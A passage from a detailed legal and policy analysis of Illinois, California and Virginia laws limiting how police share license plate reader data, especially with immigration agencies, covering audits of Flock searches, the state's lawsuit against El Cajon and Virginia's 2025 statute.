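The statute leaves room for that argument because it bans allowing access "for the purpose of" enforcing certain laws without specifying whose purpose counts. The phrase more naturally refers to the searching agency's purpose, since a village that opens its cameras to others is not investigating anything itself. But a village that ticked the wrong box could reply that it never allowed access for immigration enforcement. This defense would probably matter more in a prosecution than in an order to change the settings.

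### The 262 immigration-related searches

The Texas case led the Secretary's office to audit Flock data from the suburb of Mount Prospect. The office found that officers elsewhere had given an immigration-related reason for 262 searches between January 14 and April 30, 2025, an average of between two and three a day. The village learned of the searches on June 11, and Giannoulias made them public the next day.

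Giannoulias said that 46 out-of-state agencies had run searches of Illinois records that violated the law. Shaw Local reports that his office told Flock to block the agencies, which could regain access once they showed that they complied. Flock said it had removed 47 agencies since May.

Flock revoked access if an agency had affirmed compliance with Illinois law and then run "multiple searches" for forbidden reasons. This test was fairly lenient, since an agency could run a single immigration search and keep its access.

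The legal case against these agencies is strong. A sheriff or police department in another state clearly belongs to a "state or local jurisdiction." The ban also refers to "a law" that permits detention based on immigration status, without requiring it to be a state law. The ban therefore covers an Oklahoma officer who looks up a plate to help ICE enforce federal immigration law.

The evidence is less certain than the law because the audit counted search reasons. Its figure of 262 could be too high or too low in the same ways as the count from Danville's log.

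Nobody has shown that the searches led ICE to anyone. The Daily Herald's *Mount Prospect chief meeting with legislators amid license-plate reader controversy* reports that Eterno, the police chief, told village officials that none of the vehicles had appeared on Mount Prospect's cameras. Eterno also said that no Mount Prospect officer had run the searches or contacted the agencies that did.

The village would probably have had trouble verifying the claim about the vehicles. Flock's monthly logs do not record results, and Mount Prospect keeps its camera data for 30 days unless someone downloads it as evidence. By June 11, the system should have deleted almost everything that a search between January and April could have found. Eterno may have had other records from Flock, but the statement deserves some caution.

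The village also offered an explanation that does not quite match Flock Safety's account. It wrote that Flock already had filters for immigration and abortion searches, which appeared to have stopped thousands of them, but that more than 200 had got through for unknown reasons. Flock, however, said it launched its tool for blocking such searches on June 12, 2025, six weeks after the last of the 262 searches. Either Flock's statement left out an earlier filter, or the village misunderstood what the company had told it.

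Mount Prospect went further than the law requires. It left National Lookup, canceled its agreements with agencies that had broken Illinois law and revoked access for every agency outside the state. It also promised regular audits of searches by its own officers and outsiders. In effect, the village now restricts out-of-state access by who is searching rather than why. Police in Indiana can't use the cameras to find a stolen car, but the village no longer has to trust the search reasons they enter.

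About 80 other Illinois agencies had enabled nationwide lookup by mistake, according to the Daily Herald, and Mount Prospect predicted that audits elsewhere would find similar searches. In a June memo (Johnson (2025), in *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)*), police chief Shatonya Johnson of nearby Oak Park had to reassure the village board about possible violations in Danville and Mount Prospect, and described her department's own safeguards.

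### The audit of 12 agencies and the Forest Park case

Giannoulias followed the Mount Prospect inquiry with a sample audit of Flock data sharing at 12 local law enforcement agencies. In late August 2025 his office announced that CBP had gained access to Illinois cameras through the federal pilot that Flock had not disclosed to its customers. He ordered Flock to cut off CBP's access and called the sharing "a clear violation of the state law," according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*.

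The announcement blamed Flock for lacking proper safeguards but said the company's leadership had been unaware of the pilot. Senator Wyden later criticized Flock much more harshly.

More than 500 law enforcement agencies in Illinois use Flock's plate readers, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Flock’s controversial license plate readers*, so the audit's sample of 12 covered at most about one in 40. The audit established that CBP had access but not how much of the state's data CBP searched. The announcement did not name the 12 agencies or give the number of CBP searches, the reasons for them or their results.

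The audit therefore did not show that CBP had used Illinois data for immigration enforcement. Beilin made this point for Flock, arguing that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking or another matter outside civil immigration enforcement. Langley had described the pilots' aims in similar terms.

Some of the searches probably concerned immigration, since Border Patrol users gave that reason for some searches in Washington State's logs. CBP searched nationwide, and Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* reports that its searches covered Illinois cameras. But the Secretary's office published nothing confirming an immigration purpose.

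About a week after the Flock announcement, the office reported a second case. The police department in Forest Park, another Chicago suburb, had given CBP access to its plate data through a system from Motorola Solutions, a Flock competitor. At the Secretary's direction, Motorola worked with the department to shut off sharing with CBP and other federal agencies.

Forest Park shows that CBP's access to Illinois data did not depend on Flock's pilot, because a department could also give a federal agency access to its cameras through another company's software. The announcement did not cover whether the department had meant to give CBP access, how often CBP had searched the data or why.

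Other federal agencies had access to Illinois cameras. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, examined the public pages where 14 Illinois departments list their sharing partners. In late August, more than two months after the state got 46 agencies blocked, those 14 still shared with 551 agencies outside Illinois, including the US Postal Inspection Service, an Air Force base and the inspector general of the General Services Administration. Sharing with the out-of-state police departments on the list was legal only if each had made the written declaration. It is less clear that the federal agencies needed one.

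### Whether the ban covers federal agencies

The ban applies to sharing with "any state or local jurisdiction," and CBP is neither a state nor a local body. The written declaration has a similar gap. It applies to an "out-of-state law enforcement agency," and the section defines a law enforcement agency as a state or local agency, a unit of local government or a private entity. To qualify, any of these must enforce state, county or municipal laws or manage the custody of detained people. The definition does not mention federal agencies.

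A literal reading would have strange results. A Texas deputy could not search Illinois cameras to help ICE, but ICE could search them itself. A private company that runs an immigration detention center might count as a law enforcement agency, while the federal agency that hired it would not.

Early versions of House Bill 3326 did name the federal government. The table shows how the bill changed from its introduction to the final text in 2023.

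| Version | Treatment of the federal government | Whom the purpose ban names | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, February 17 | May receive data if it first discloses a crime that Illinois law also recognizes | States with certain abortion restrictions | Not mentioned |
| House Amendment 2, March 22 | On the list of permitted recipients | "Any state" | Laws that criminalize undocumented status |
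| House Amendment 3, May 1 | On the list of permitted recipients | "Any state" | Laws that permit detention or investigation based on immigration status |
| House Amendment 4, May 4 | Not mentioned in the official synopsis | "Any state" | Same as Amendment 3 |
| Senate Amendment 1, May 16, and final law | Not mentioned | "Any state or local jurisdiction" | Same as Amendment 3 |

The original text of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3326* (2023) allowed sharing only to find a vehicle or person reasonably suspected of being subject to an active warrant, being involved in a crime, violating the Vehicle Code or being the subject of a missing-person alert. A federal agency would also have had to disclose a "criminal predicate," a suspected crime that would also violate Illinois law. Being in the country without permission is not an Illinois crime, so the original text, which never mentioned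 immigration, would probably have kept CBP from using the data for civil immigration enforcement more reliably than the final law does.

Lawmakers then moved toward a ban by purpose. The second House version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3326* (2023), permitted sharing with the federal government without a purpose limit and applied that limit only to sharing with "any state." The General Assembly's next version made the same distinction.

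The fourth House amendment replaced the whole bill and dropped the list of recipients. The House passed the amended bill 72 to 39 on May 10. A Senate text with the same title as the earlier House version, *Amendment to House Bill 3326* (2023), then added the definitions and inserted "or local jurisdiction" into the ban. The Senate approved the bill 39 to 15, the House agreed 69 to 34, and the governor signed it on August 11, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3326* (2023).

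Flock has disputed the Secretary's legal conclusions and denied that it broke the law. The best argument for the company comes from the bill's drafts. Lawmakers had treated "the federal government" and "any state" separately for weeks. When they widened the ban in the Senate, they added local governments but not federal ones, although they clearly knew how to name them.

The sponsors' descriptions of the law also help Flock. Williams presented it as a way to stop out-of-state police from getting the data, and the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus described the declaration as a duty of out-of-state agencies. Even if the ban covers CBP, the state would still have to show that CBP had a forbidden purpose.

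The state can answer that lawmakers deleted the text that allowed sharing with the federal government, perhaps because they no longer wanted to allow it. Laws that permit detention based on immigration status are mostly federal, so the state can also argue that a ban on helping to enforce them would achieve little if it stopped local police from searching on ICE's behalf but let ICE and CBP search directly. Finally, the state can argue that access the departments did not know about is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep plate information confidential.

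Flock has the better argument from the law's wording, but the Secretary's reading better fits its purpose. A court could rule for either side, and none appears to have ruled on the question. Giannoulias was therefore too confident in calling CBP's access a "clear violation", particularly as the audit did not show why CBP was searching.

The state's TRUST Act, a non-cooperation law, offers a second ground. According to Shaw Local's summary, it bars local police from assisting federal immigration enforcement without a criminal warrant. The act deals directly with federal agencies, so it doesn't have the gap in section 2-130. After the CBP finding, Giannoulias asked local departments to check whether their agreements with Flock complied with the act.

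But the TRUST Act restricts police departments, so the state can't easily use it against Flock. It is also unclear whether a department "assists" CBP by ticking a box for National Lookup without knowing that CBP is on the network. The state has a better case against Forest Park, where the department itself gave CBP access. Even there, the state would need evidence that CBP used the data for immigration enforcement. Eterno said that Mount Prospect had never violated the act, and nothing in the published findings contradicts that.

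Each law covers some of what the other misses. Section 2-130 can stop an Illinois department from sharing plate-reader data with a Texas deputy who is working for ICE, and the TRUST Act can stop it from helping ICE directly. Neither law clearly covers Flock's decision to let a federal agency onto the network without telling its customers.

### The referral to the Attorney General and later outcomes

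In June 2025 the Secretary's office contacted the Illinois Attorney General about possible criminal charges. Because section 2-130 sets no penalty, prosecutors would have needed to find an offense in another law.

In late August the Secretary's office was still "conducting an investigation" and talking with the Attorney General, but it would not give Adams details. Flock said it was unaware of any ongoing investigation. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have brought charges, sued or reached a settlement over the immigration searches or CBP's access. The Secretary's office said after Forest Park that its audits would continue, but no later finding of similar importance seems to have become public.

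The state also uses and funds the technology it polices. Adams found that the Attorney General's office and the Illinois State Police both had access to Flock data, for which the State Police paid about $50,000 a year. State grants to fight retail crime had paid for many of the new cameras, according to Unraveled Press' *Eyes on the heartland*. This may help explain why the state concentrated on fixing the sharing and did not try to remove the cameras, though it does not show that the Attorney General went easy on Flock.

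Illinois prosecutors have charged individual officers. In October 2026, a Waukegan officer faced five counts of official misconduct after the department found "numerous" searches of vehicles belonging to its employees and people associated with them. *Flock coverage roundup* (Miller, 2026) lists this among recent cases of alleged plate-reader misuse, along with an investigation of an officer in Warrenville. In December, the Saline County sheriff suspended use of Flock after prosecutors charged a former deputy with misusing it (Ritter and Parker, 2026, *Saline County Sheriff's Office suspends use of Flock system*).

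The Waukegan charges suggest that an officer can be prosecuted for misusing police databases even though section 2-130 has no penalty of its own. But the officer in that case allegedly looked up colleagues. It would be much harder to charge a department that chose the wrong setting, or an officer in another state who ran a search for ICE.

Evanston switched off its 19 Flock cameras after the August finding and sent the company a termination notice, effective September 26, 2025. Flock contested the termination as a breach of contract. Oak Park also moved to end its relationship with Flock. Springfield kept its cameras, and its police chief said the city did not share plate data with federal agencies.

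Mount Prospect also stayed with Flock. Its board approved a two-year, $137,000 renewal covering the 10 fixed cameras already in place, a portable one and 13 more awaiting permits. Flock had told the village it was adding safeguards, including automated audits to flag search terms that break Illinois law.

The state law lacks penalties, but Arlington Heights added some through its contract with Flock. The village let two Flock contracts expire in the summer of 2025 because of the controversy, then agreed to a new one in March 2026. The Arlington Cardinal (2026) describes it as the first in Illinois with penalties for unauthorized use. Such a contract protects only the village that signs it. Bills in the legislature would require annual audits and create criminal penalties statewide, but the Chicago Sun-Times reported that neither had made it out of committee.

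## California: a ban by recipient and the state's lawsuit against El Cajon

California lets police share plate data only with another "public agency," whatever the purpose. In the state's lawsuit against the city of El Cajon, both sides agree that this rule bars sharing with federal agencies such as ICE, but they disagree about whether it bars sharing with police in other states. Illinois's law, by contrast, clearly covers out-of-state police but might not cover federal agencies.

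### What Senate Bill 34 requires

The legislature passed Senate Bill 34 (SB 34) in 2015, and it took effect the next year. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.55* reproduces the law's sharing rule, which bars a public agency from selling, sharing or transferring plate data except to "another public agency," and only when "otherwise permitted by law." Data hosting does not count as sharing, so a police department can keep its records on Flock's servers without breaking the rule.

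The law defines a public agency as "the state, any city, county, or city and county," including their departments and subdivisions, such as the police. It does not list federal bodies. The full definition appears in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*, the state's main brief against El Cajon. The lawsuit depends largely on whether "any city" includes a city in Texas.

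If the law bars police in Arizona from receiving California data, it bars them even when they need the data to find a kidnapped child. That is a serious drawback, but any ban by recipient has the advantage that a department's sharing list is enough to prove a violation.

SB 34 also requires anyone who operates plate readers to protect the data from unauthorized access and to have a usage and privacy policy. Agencies that use the data need such a policy too, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis. A public agency must let residents comment at a public meeting before it starts a plate-reader program.

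The law sets no fine or criminal penalty, but section 1798.90.54 of the Civil Code lets people harmed by a violation sue anyone who knowingly caused the harm. A court can award actual damages of at least $2,500, attorney's fees, and, if the defendant willfully or recklessly disregarded the law, punitive damages. It can also order the defendant to stop. Police departments can be sued because the law counts public agencies as "persons."

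### When a California officer searches for ICE

An ICE agent with no access to California cameras can still ask a California officer to look up a plate. SB 34 allows the officer to search other California departments' cameras, because both sides are public agencies. But the officer can't legally tell ICE where the car was, because that would pass plate data to an agency that isn't allowed to receive it.

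The same favor can violate the California Values Act, or Senate Bill 54 (SB 54), a 2017 non-cooperation law. It forbids California police to use money or staff to investigate, detect or arrest people for immigration enforcement. They also may not give immigration authorities personal information, such as a home or work address, unless it is publicly available. The act defines immigration enforcement to include enforcing all civil immigration law and the criminal laws that punish people for entering, re-entering, being in or working in the country. Police can still join task forces with federal agencies if the main purpose isn't immigration enforcement and the police meet certain other conditions.

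If a Los Angeles detective looks up a plate for an ICE deportation officer and finds nothing, the detective could argue under SB 34 that he or she shared no plate data. That argument does not work under SB 54, because the detective still spent work time on immigration enforcement.

If HSI wants sightings of a plate for a child abuse case, SB 54 does not prohibit sharing them, but SB 34 still does. SB 34's sharing rule has no exception for serious crimes or joint task forces, which must make some legitimate investigations harder.

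The two laws' implications are less clear for the departments whose cameras the detective searched. They shared data with another California agency, which SB 34 allows. But the sharing must also comply with other laws, and SB 54 forbids what the detective was doing. A department that knew the purpose of the search would have a weak defense, but one that learned of it from a search log a month later could fairly say that it had agreed only to lawful searches.

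Attorney General Rob Bonta's office holds that officers may not check plate databases for federal or out-of-state police at all, according to The Record's *California AG sues city for allowing out-of-state searches*. SB 34 supports this only indirectly, since it restricts selling, sharing and transferring data but does not mention searching for someone else. The difference is small in practice, because an officer who runs a plate for ICE will nearly always share the result.

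In June 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that police in Southern California had broken SB 34 more than 100 times in the previous month by sharing plate data with federal agents. The Los Angeles Police Department and the sheriff's departments of San Diego and Orange counties had run searches on behalf of ICE and CBP. The evidence came from a database of searches that the anti-surveillance group Oakland Privacy had obtained, according to the same story in The Markup (2025).

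This evidence is stronger than similar evidence in Illinois. In an Illinois log, a search run for HSI might concern retail theft, which the state's law allows. In California, SB 34 forbids giving HSI the data whatever the purpose, so the main uncertainty is whether the officer shared the results. The purpose still matters under SB 54, and because CBP and HSI both investigate smuggling, some of the 100 searches may have broken only SB 34.

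Limiting access to California agencies would not have stopped any of these searches, because the officers who ran them worked for California departments, which are allowed on each other's sharing lists. A department could therefore pass a check of its sharing list even if its own officers, or those of neighboring departments, looked up plates for ICE every day.

### The Marin settlement, the 71 agencies and the 2023 bulletin

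For years, many California police departments also gave outsiders direct access to their cameras. According to the California Attorney General's brief, the State Auditor warned in February 2020 that police needed to make "more informed decisions about sharing their ALPR data." At least 230 agencies in the state were using plate readers by then. Los Angeles alone stored 320 million images, and 99.9 percent of them showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist when recorded.

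In the first important lawsuit, a private one, activists represented by the ACLU and EFF sued the Marin County sheriff in 2021 for sharing drivers' locations with ICE, CBP and other agencies outside California. The county settled in June 2022, agreeing to share only with other California law enforcement agencies and to pay $49,000 in attorney's fees, according to inewsource (2022), a San Diego news site. Two police departments in San Diego County also had to rethink how they handled the data. But the settlement bound only the parties that signed it, so it did not require other departments to change their practices.

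In 2023, civil liberties groups accused 71 California law enforcement agencies of breaking SB 34. That October, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent a bulletin to every state and local law enforcement agency. It advised that federal agencies and police in other states are not public agencies under the law, so California police may not share plate data with them.

The bulletin encouraged departments to check that their user agreements "do not allow access to agencies other than state and local agencies," apart from permitted data hosts and towing services (California Attorney General (2023)). It also told them to consider the sharing rule when answering public records requests or legal demands for plate data. Police can dispute the state's opinion of the law, as El Cajon later did, but after October 2023 departments could not easily claim they didn't know it.

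Civil liberties groups agreed with the bulletin but thought police were ignoring it. In January 2024, ACLU of Northern California's *Response to the Office of the Attorney General's Information Bulletin* (2024) commended Bonta but complained about dozens of agencies. A grand jury found that summer that the Sacramento police and the county sheriff's office were lax, and said that sharing plate data with out-of-state agencies, including the federal government, violated SB 34, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

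Even after the Marin settlement, the sheriff's office may not have complied with its terms. The Point Reyes Light reported in autumn 2026 that search logs from the last months of 2024 show the office again sharing plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies, including 254,131 times in November. In *Marin County Sheriff's Office Shared Automated License Plate Reader Information*, the ACLU of Northern California called on the sheriff to investigate and explain. The ACLU and EFF also requested records to find out whether the sharing had stopped.

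The November figure works out at about 8,500 searches a day, so most were probably nationwide searches that happened to include Marin County's cameras. If so, the sheriff's office may have broken the settlement through a setting nobody had checked. That would be less serious than deliberately helping ICE, but the county had good reason to check because it had already been sued over this.

### What the state alleges against El Cajon

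El Cajon is a city of about 100,000 people east of San Diego. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026) analyzes the city's Flock search logs, which begin in July 2023, three months before the bulletin.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office wrote to El Cajon's police in August 2024 to explain the sharing limits. It repeated them in a call with the city attorney on June 25, 2025, and on August 21 it asked the city to confirm by September 12 that it would stop sharing data outside those limits. The city did not respond. Bonta sued the city, its police department and its police chief, Jeremiah Larson, on October 3. The state had written to 20 cities, and all but El Cajon came into compliance, according to Hoodline's *Bonta Tells El Cajon To Hit The Brakes* (2026).

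California accuses El Cajon in the lawsuit of sharing plate data with law enforcement agencies in 26 states. The Record describes these as searches that El Cajon officers ran for police elsewhere, but the state's brief describes direct access, in which outside officers can themselves search the cameras. The evidence comes from El Cajon's public page on Flock's website, which lists the agencies the city shares with. In January 2026 the list included more than 100 state and local agencies outside California, such as the sheriff's offices of Brevard County, Florida, and Shelby County, Tennessee. The cameras had detected more than 682,000 vehicles in the previous 30 days.

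KGTV's *California AG Bonta sues El Cajon* adds the federal government to the list of recipients. But the brief names only state and local agencies, and notes that El Cajon agrees SB 34 bars sharing with federal agencies. The state is concerned that police in another state could pass on the data, which California law no longer protects once it leaves the state.

Outside access to El Cajon's data used to be much wider, according to search logs the city released in February 2026 in response to a records request. HaveIBeenFlocked found that until March 2025, between about 3,000 and 3,500 agencies searched the data each month, most of them from other states. In April the number fell from 3,469 to 558, and searches by agencies identifiable as out-of-state dropped to almost none.

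According to HaveIBeenFlocked, this is most likely when Flock turned off nationwide searching for its California customers, since logs from Santa Cruz show a similar break. If that is right, Flock left the feature available in California for about 17 months after the bulletin. The El Cajon logs run from July 2023 to January 2026 and contain about 16.5 million entries for searches of the city's data, roughly 350 for every search by its own officers.

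The drop also makes El Cajon's case different from Mount Prospect's. The Illinois village blamed its out-of-state searches on a box it had ticked by mistake. In El Cajon, the out-of-state access that remained after April 2025 was probably direct sharing, which someone at the department has to approve for each agency. The city argues that the sharing is legal and does not claim it was an accident.

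Nobody outside the police can tell how many of the searches concerned immigration, because El Cajon blacked out every search reason and plate before releasing the logs. Those redactions would make a violation very hard to prove in Illinois, but they hardly affect California's case because SB 34 restricts sharing based on who receives the data.

### The order sought and the arguments on each side

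The state asked the San Diego Superior Court for a judgment that would:

- order El Cajon to stop sharing plate data with out-of-state agencies
- declare that SB 34 prohibits sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies
- permanently bar El Cajon from such sharing unless a court lawfully orders it

The first of these is a writ of mandate, an order that makes officials carry out a duty when the law gives them no choice. The state argues in its brief that "shall not" in SB 34 creates such a duty, so El Cajon's opinion of the rule is irrelevant. The brief does not ask for money. To comply, the city would mostly need to change its sharing settings in Flock, as many other California departments have done.

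Larson denied any violation in an email reported by KPBS's *CA Attorney General sues El Cajon over license plate reader data* (2025). The city argues that police in other states are public agencies too. Escondido, another city in San Diego County, used to interpret the law the same way, according to inewsource (2025), although SB 34's sponsor disagreed. Escondido has since changed its practice.

The law's wording gives El Cajon some support. Houston is a city, and the law refers to "any city," when lawmakers could have written "any city in California." This interpretation also fits El Cajon's concession about ICE, since a federal agency does not belong to a state, city or county.

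But under El Cajon's reading, the Houston police could receive the data and the Texas state police could not, because "the state" in a California statute can hardly mean Texas. It is hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted that. If "the state" means California, it is more natural to read the cities and counties listed after it as Californian too.

California makes this point about the words "the state" and adds an argument from the rule on public meetings, which is in the same section and also uses the term "public agency." It argues that California can't make a city in Alabama hold a hearing before it buys cameras, so "public agency" must mean a California agency in that rule. El Cajon could reply that the hearing rule doesn't reach Alabama, whatever the definition says. That reading is possible, but courts usually give a defined term the same meaning throughout a law.

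The drafting history also favors the state. SB 34's predecessor, a failed 2014 bill, defined a public agency as "every state agency and every local agency." SB 34 began with the same words, but lawmakers changed them to "the state" and its local governments in July 2015. The brief presents this change as a deliberate choice to keep the data in California. The new wording is narrower, but none of the committee report passages quoted in the brief give that reason for the change.

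The state's weakest argument relies on a 2025 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have referred to sharing with "other California state law enforcement agencies," which the state cites as confirmation of Bonta's view. A bill that never became law is poor evidence of what a different legislature meant ten years earlier. El Cajon could even argue that lawmakers would not have needed the clearer wording if SB 34 already said the same thing. Although it also failed, a 2023 bill helps the state slightly more, because its proposed findings said outright that SB 34 already prohibited the sharing at issue (California Legislature (2023)).

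El Cajon's mayor, Bill Wells, supports federal immigration enforcement, KPBS reports. He responded to the lawsuit by appealing to the idea of a "sovereign city," according to WTOP's *California sues, says El Cajon police are illegally sharing license plate info* (2025). That argument is unlikely to help in court. The state's brief cites a 2025 appeals court decision against Huntington Beach, whose voter identification rule conflicted with state law.

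The public-safety argument for sharing is stronger than the legal one. Interstate 8 runs through El Cajon to Arizona, so a stolen car can be in another state within a few hours. Police there may never think to call El Cajon, but a search that covers the city's cameras would show them where the car had been. SB 34 restricts only what California police share, but departments elsewhere may not share their data with El Cajon if they get none in return.

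The city also points to its safeguards. It deletes plate data after 30 days unless it is needed for an active investigation, requires outside agencies to give a reason for each search, and rejects searches related to immigration (KPBS, 2025). These measures are worth having, but El Cajon can't reject an immigration search if the officer describes it as something else.

Critics told KPBS that the city loses control once it shares the data. KPBS found immigration-related searches by police in Florida, Nebraska, Missouri and Pennsylvania in plate-reader data from Johnson County, Texas, where the sheriff's office had searched nationwide for the woman who had an abortion.

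Even if a court fully accepted the safety argument, it would still have to apply SB 34 as written. Lawmakers could have allowed out-of-state sharing for stolen cars or violent crimes, as Illinois does, but they did not. Bonta said in a statement quoted by the Times of San Diego (2025) that they had passed the law "to ensure information about Californians remains here in California." Police in neighboring San Diego interpret the law the same way. Their internal order from June 2025, *Sharing of Automated License Plate Recognition Data per SB34* (San Diego Police Department, 2025), says that the law does not allow sharing with private entities, out-of-state police or federal agencies.

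The state has a much stronger case. El Cajon's best argument rests on the single word "any," and the city has trouble explaining why the law would allow sharing with another state's city police but not with its state police.

### The case so far

The state filed its main brief in January 2026. KGTV's *California AG continues legal battle against El Cajon* reported that the city was still sharing data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Judge Richard Whitney's court scheduled a hearing for February 19. *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026) reported that the case was still in court on October 21, more than two years after the state's first letter to the city.

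Bonta hopes the lawsuit will settle whether police outside California can have the data, inewsource reports. A trial court win would settle it only for El Cajon, because California trial court rulings do not bind other courts. A published appeals decision would bind trial courts across the state. The legislature could also settle the question by changing the definition, but a 2026 bill to tighten the sharing rules failed (CalMatters, *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*, 2026).

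### Private lawsuits

A driver can sue under SB 34 without waiting for the Attorney General, but must meet a harder test by showing that the defendant knowingly caused harm. Two appeals decisions in 2026 dealt with weaknesses in a company's privacy policy and with the collection of data, and neither concerned police who shared it.

In February 2026 a state appeals court in San Francisco let a driver's claim against a parking garage continue, ruling only that the driver had alleged enough for the case to go ahead. The driver alleged that the garage used plate readers without publicly displaying the required usage and privacy policy. Baiardo, Le and colleagues (2026) warn businesses in *California’s Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* that such claims are becoming more common.

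In July a San Diego appeals court refused to revive a class action against a company that supplies plate readers. It held that collecting plate data is not in itself a harm, according to California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone* (2026).

The July ruling leaves room for lawsuits by drivers whose data reached ICE, since passing someone's movements to an agency that wants to deport them goes well beyond collection. But such drivers would struggle to find out that this had happened, because Flock's logs do not record what a search found, and El Cajon removed the plates from the logs it released. Someone whom ICE arrested and whose court file mentions a plate reader would be best placed to sue. Even then, a department could say it had not known that outsiders could search its cameras. Mountain View would have a fairly good case for that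 defense, since its police say Flock turned on nationwide searching without permission.

A lawsuit against Flock under SB 34 could not rely on the sharing rule, which binds only public agencies. But the duty to protect plate data from unauthorized access also applies to businesses that operate plate-reader systems. A driver could argue that Flock operates its cameras and failed in this duty when it let outside agencies search the data. Flock would probably answer that its customers are the operators and chose their own settings.

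Other cases try to limit plate readers through the California constitution. In October 2026 Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed a lawsuit over San José's network of more than 500 readers, which police search without a warrant. The judge followed an earlier appeals decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets, according to Menconi (2026), in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*. The plaintiffs, an immigrant rights group called SIREN and the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, are represented by EFF and the ACLU and can appeal. A separate federal case against the city continues. The ruling does not affect SB 34, which restricts sharing whether or not drivers have a constitutional right to privacy on the road. But SB 34 does not require San José's own police to get a warrant for searches, and the lawsuit could have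 led to that requirement. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, called the ruling "extremely disappointing."

A few days before that ruling, the ACLU sued San Diego and its police over at least 500 cameras, according to City News Service's *San Diego, SDPD sued over automated license plate readers* (2026). The lawsuit asks the court to make the city stop using plate readers, remove its streetlight cameras and delete everything they have collected, according to PANA's *ACLU sues city of San Diego and SDPD* (2026). San Diego's police had adopted Bonta's interpretation of SB 34's limits on sharing more than a year earlier, but the lawsuit disputes whether the city should have the cameras at all.

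## Virginia's 2025 sharing ban, and states that relied on general limits on helping immigration agencies

Virginia's plate-reader law, in force since July 1, 2025, limits police to a short list of uses and restricts sharing outside the state. The law does not mention immigration, and immigration enforcement is not one of the permitted uses. Journalists counted nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches in Virginia logs from the year before the law took effect, but nobody appears to have published a similar count since. Washington had no plate-reader law when its immigration-related searches came to light, so the question there was whether a lookup broke the state's law limiting help to immigration agencies.

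### What Virginia's law allows

Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced plate-reader bills in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one, according to WTOP. Virginia's law began as a recommendation from the State Crime Commission, a panel of legislators and appointees that advises the legislature on criminal law.

Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, police may use plate readers only:

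- to investigate a suspected violation of state law or a local ordinance, with reasonable suspicion that someone committed a crime
- in an active investigation of a missing or endangered person, or of a suspect or victim in human trafficking
- to receive alerts about these people, people with outstanding warrants, and stolen vehicles or plates

Being in the country without permission does not violate the Code of Virginia, so an officer can't look up a plate for that reason. Virginia's list of permitted purposes also excludes crimes that exist only in federal law, such as re-entering the country after deportation. Illinois instead named the forbidden purposes and allowed the rest.

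The statute does not define "warrant," so a department that subscribes to the FBI's "Immigration Violator" hotlist could argue that an alert based on an ICE administrative warrant concerns a person with an outstanding warrant. A court might well disagree, since the rest of the statute's list is about crime and people in danger. The argument would cover only alerts, not lookups.

Police must delete plate data after 21 days unless it is part of an ongoing investigation or court case. They keep the search log for two years. To run a search, an officer must enter a specific purpose, the type of offense in any criminal investigation and the related call or case number. The law's definition of an audit trail also covers the system's responses, so a Virginia log should record what a search found, unlike Flock's monthly logs.

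Each department must have a written policy and audit its own use at least every 30 days. By April 1 each year, it must report to the State Police on the previous year. The report covers the number of cameras and searches, the purposes of the searches, which other agencies can search the data, any unauthorized use and any outside requests for data. The department must also post the report online.

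The public cannot demand the logs, because the law exempts both plate data and search logs from Virginia's Freedom of Information Act. This exemption is a serious flaw, because researchers used logs to uncover most of the known immigration searches. The annual reports are a poor substitute because they give totals by purpose, and an officer who breaks the law is unlikely to enter "immigration" as the purpose.

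Anyone who "willfully and intentionally" misuses the system or shares data illegally commits a Class 1 misdemeanor. The state cannot use illegally obtained evidence in court, though this rule does not bind federal immigration courts. The section sets no fine for a department and gives drivers no specific right to sue.

### What the sharing ban covers

The law forbids sharing plate data with "any database of any other state, federal, private, or commercial entity." It then lists permitted sharing, mainly with other law enforcement agencies for the uses above, with prosecutors and defendants, with the vendor for maintenance, with the public in emergencies, and under a court order or court-issued subpoena.

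Virginia's statute does not expressly prohibit giving data directly to federal or out-of-state officers, according to *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026). For example, a Virginia detective might phone an FBI agent and read out the times and places at which cameras recorded a car, without putting anything into a federal database. The detective would have a reasonable defense, because courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

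The broader reading is still more convincing, because the list of permitted sharing would have little point if police could give the data to anyone who didn't store it in a database. The list allows sharing with "another law-enforcement agency," but the statute defines that term through another section of the code, which covers officers of Virginia's own police departments and sheriff's offices. An FBI agent or a Texas deputy would therefore need a court order or court-issued subpoena. An ICE administrative warrant would not be enough, because no court issues it.

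Virginia officials seem to read the law this way too. At a commission meeting in November 2026, Anton Bell, a local prosecutor and member of the commission, said that sharing plate-reader information in conversation would also be a violation, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026). The commission then recommended an exception for emergencies, which police would have little need for if they could already tell the FBI what they found.

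The law also requires a vendor such as Flock to certify that it will not sell or share Virginia data except when the police department asks it to for a permitted purpose. The vendor's contract must make the data the department's property, and the vendor must tell the department immediately about any subpoena unless it is legally barred from doing so. Rob Poggenklass of Justice Forward Virginia, a criminal justice reform group, asked what would stop the federal government from subpoenaing Flock at its headquarters in Georgia. If Flock were free to tell the department about such a subpoena, the department would at least have a chance to object.

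### Searches before July 2025

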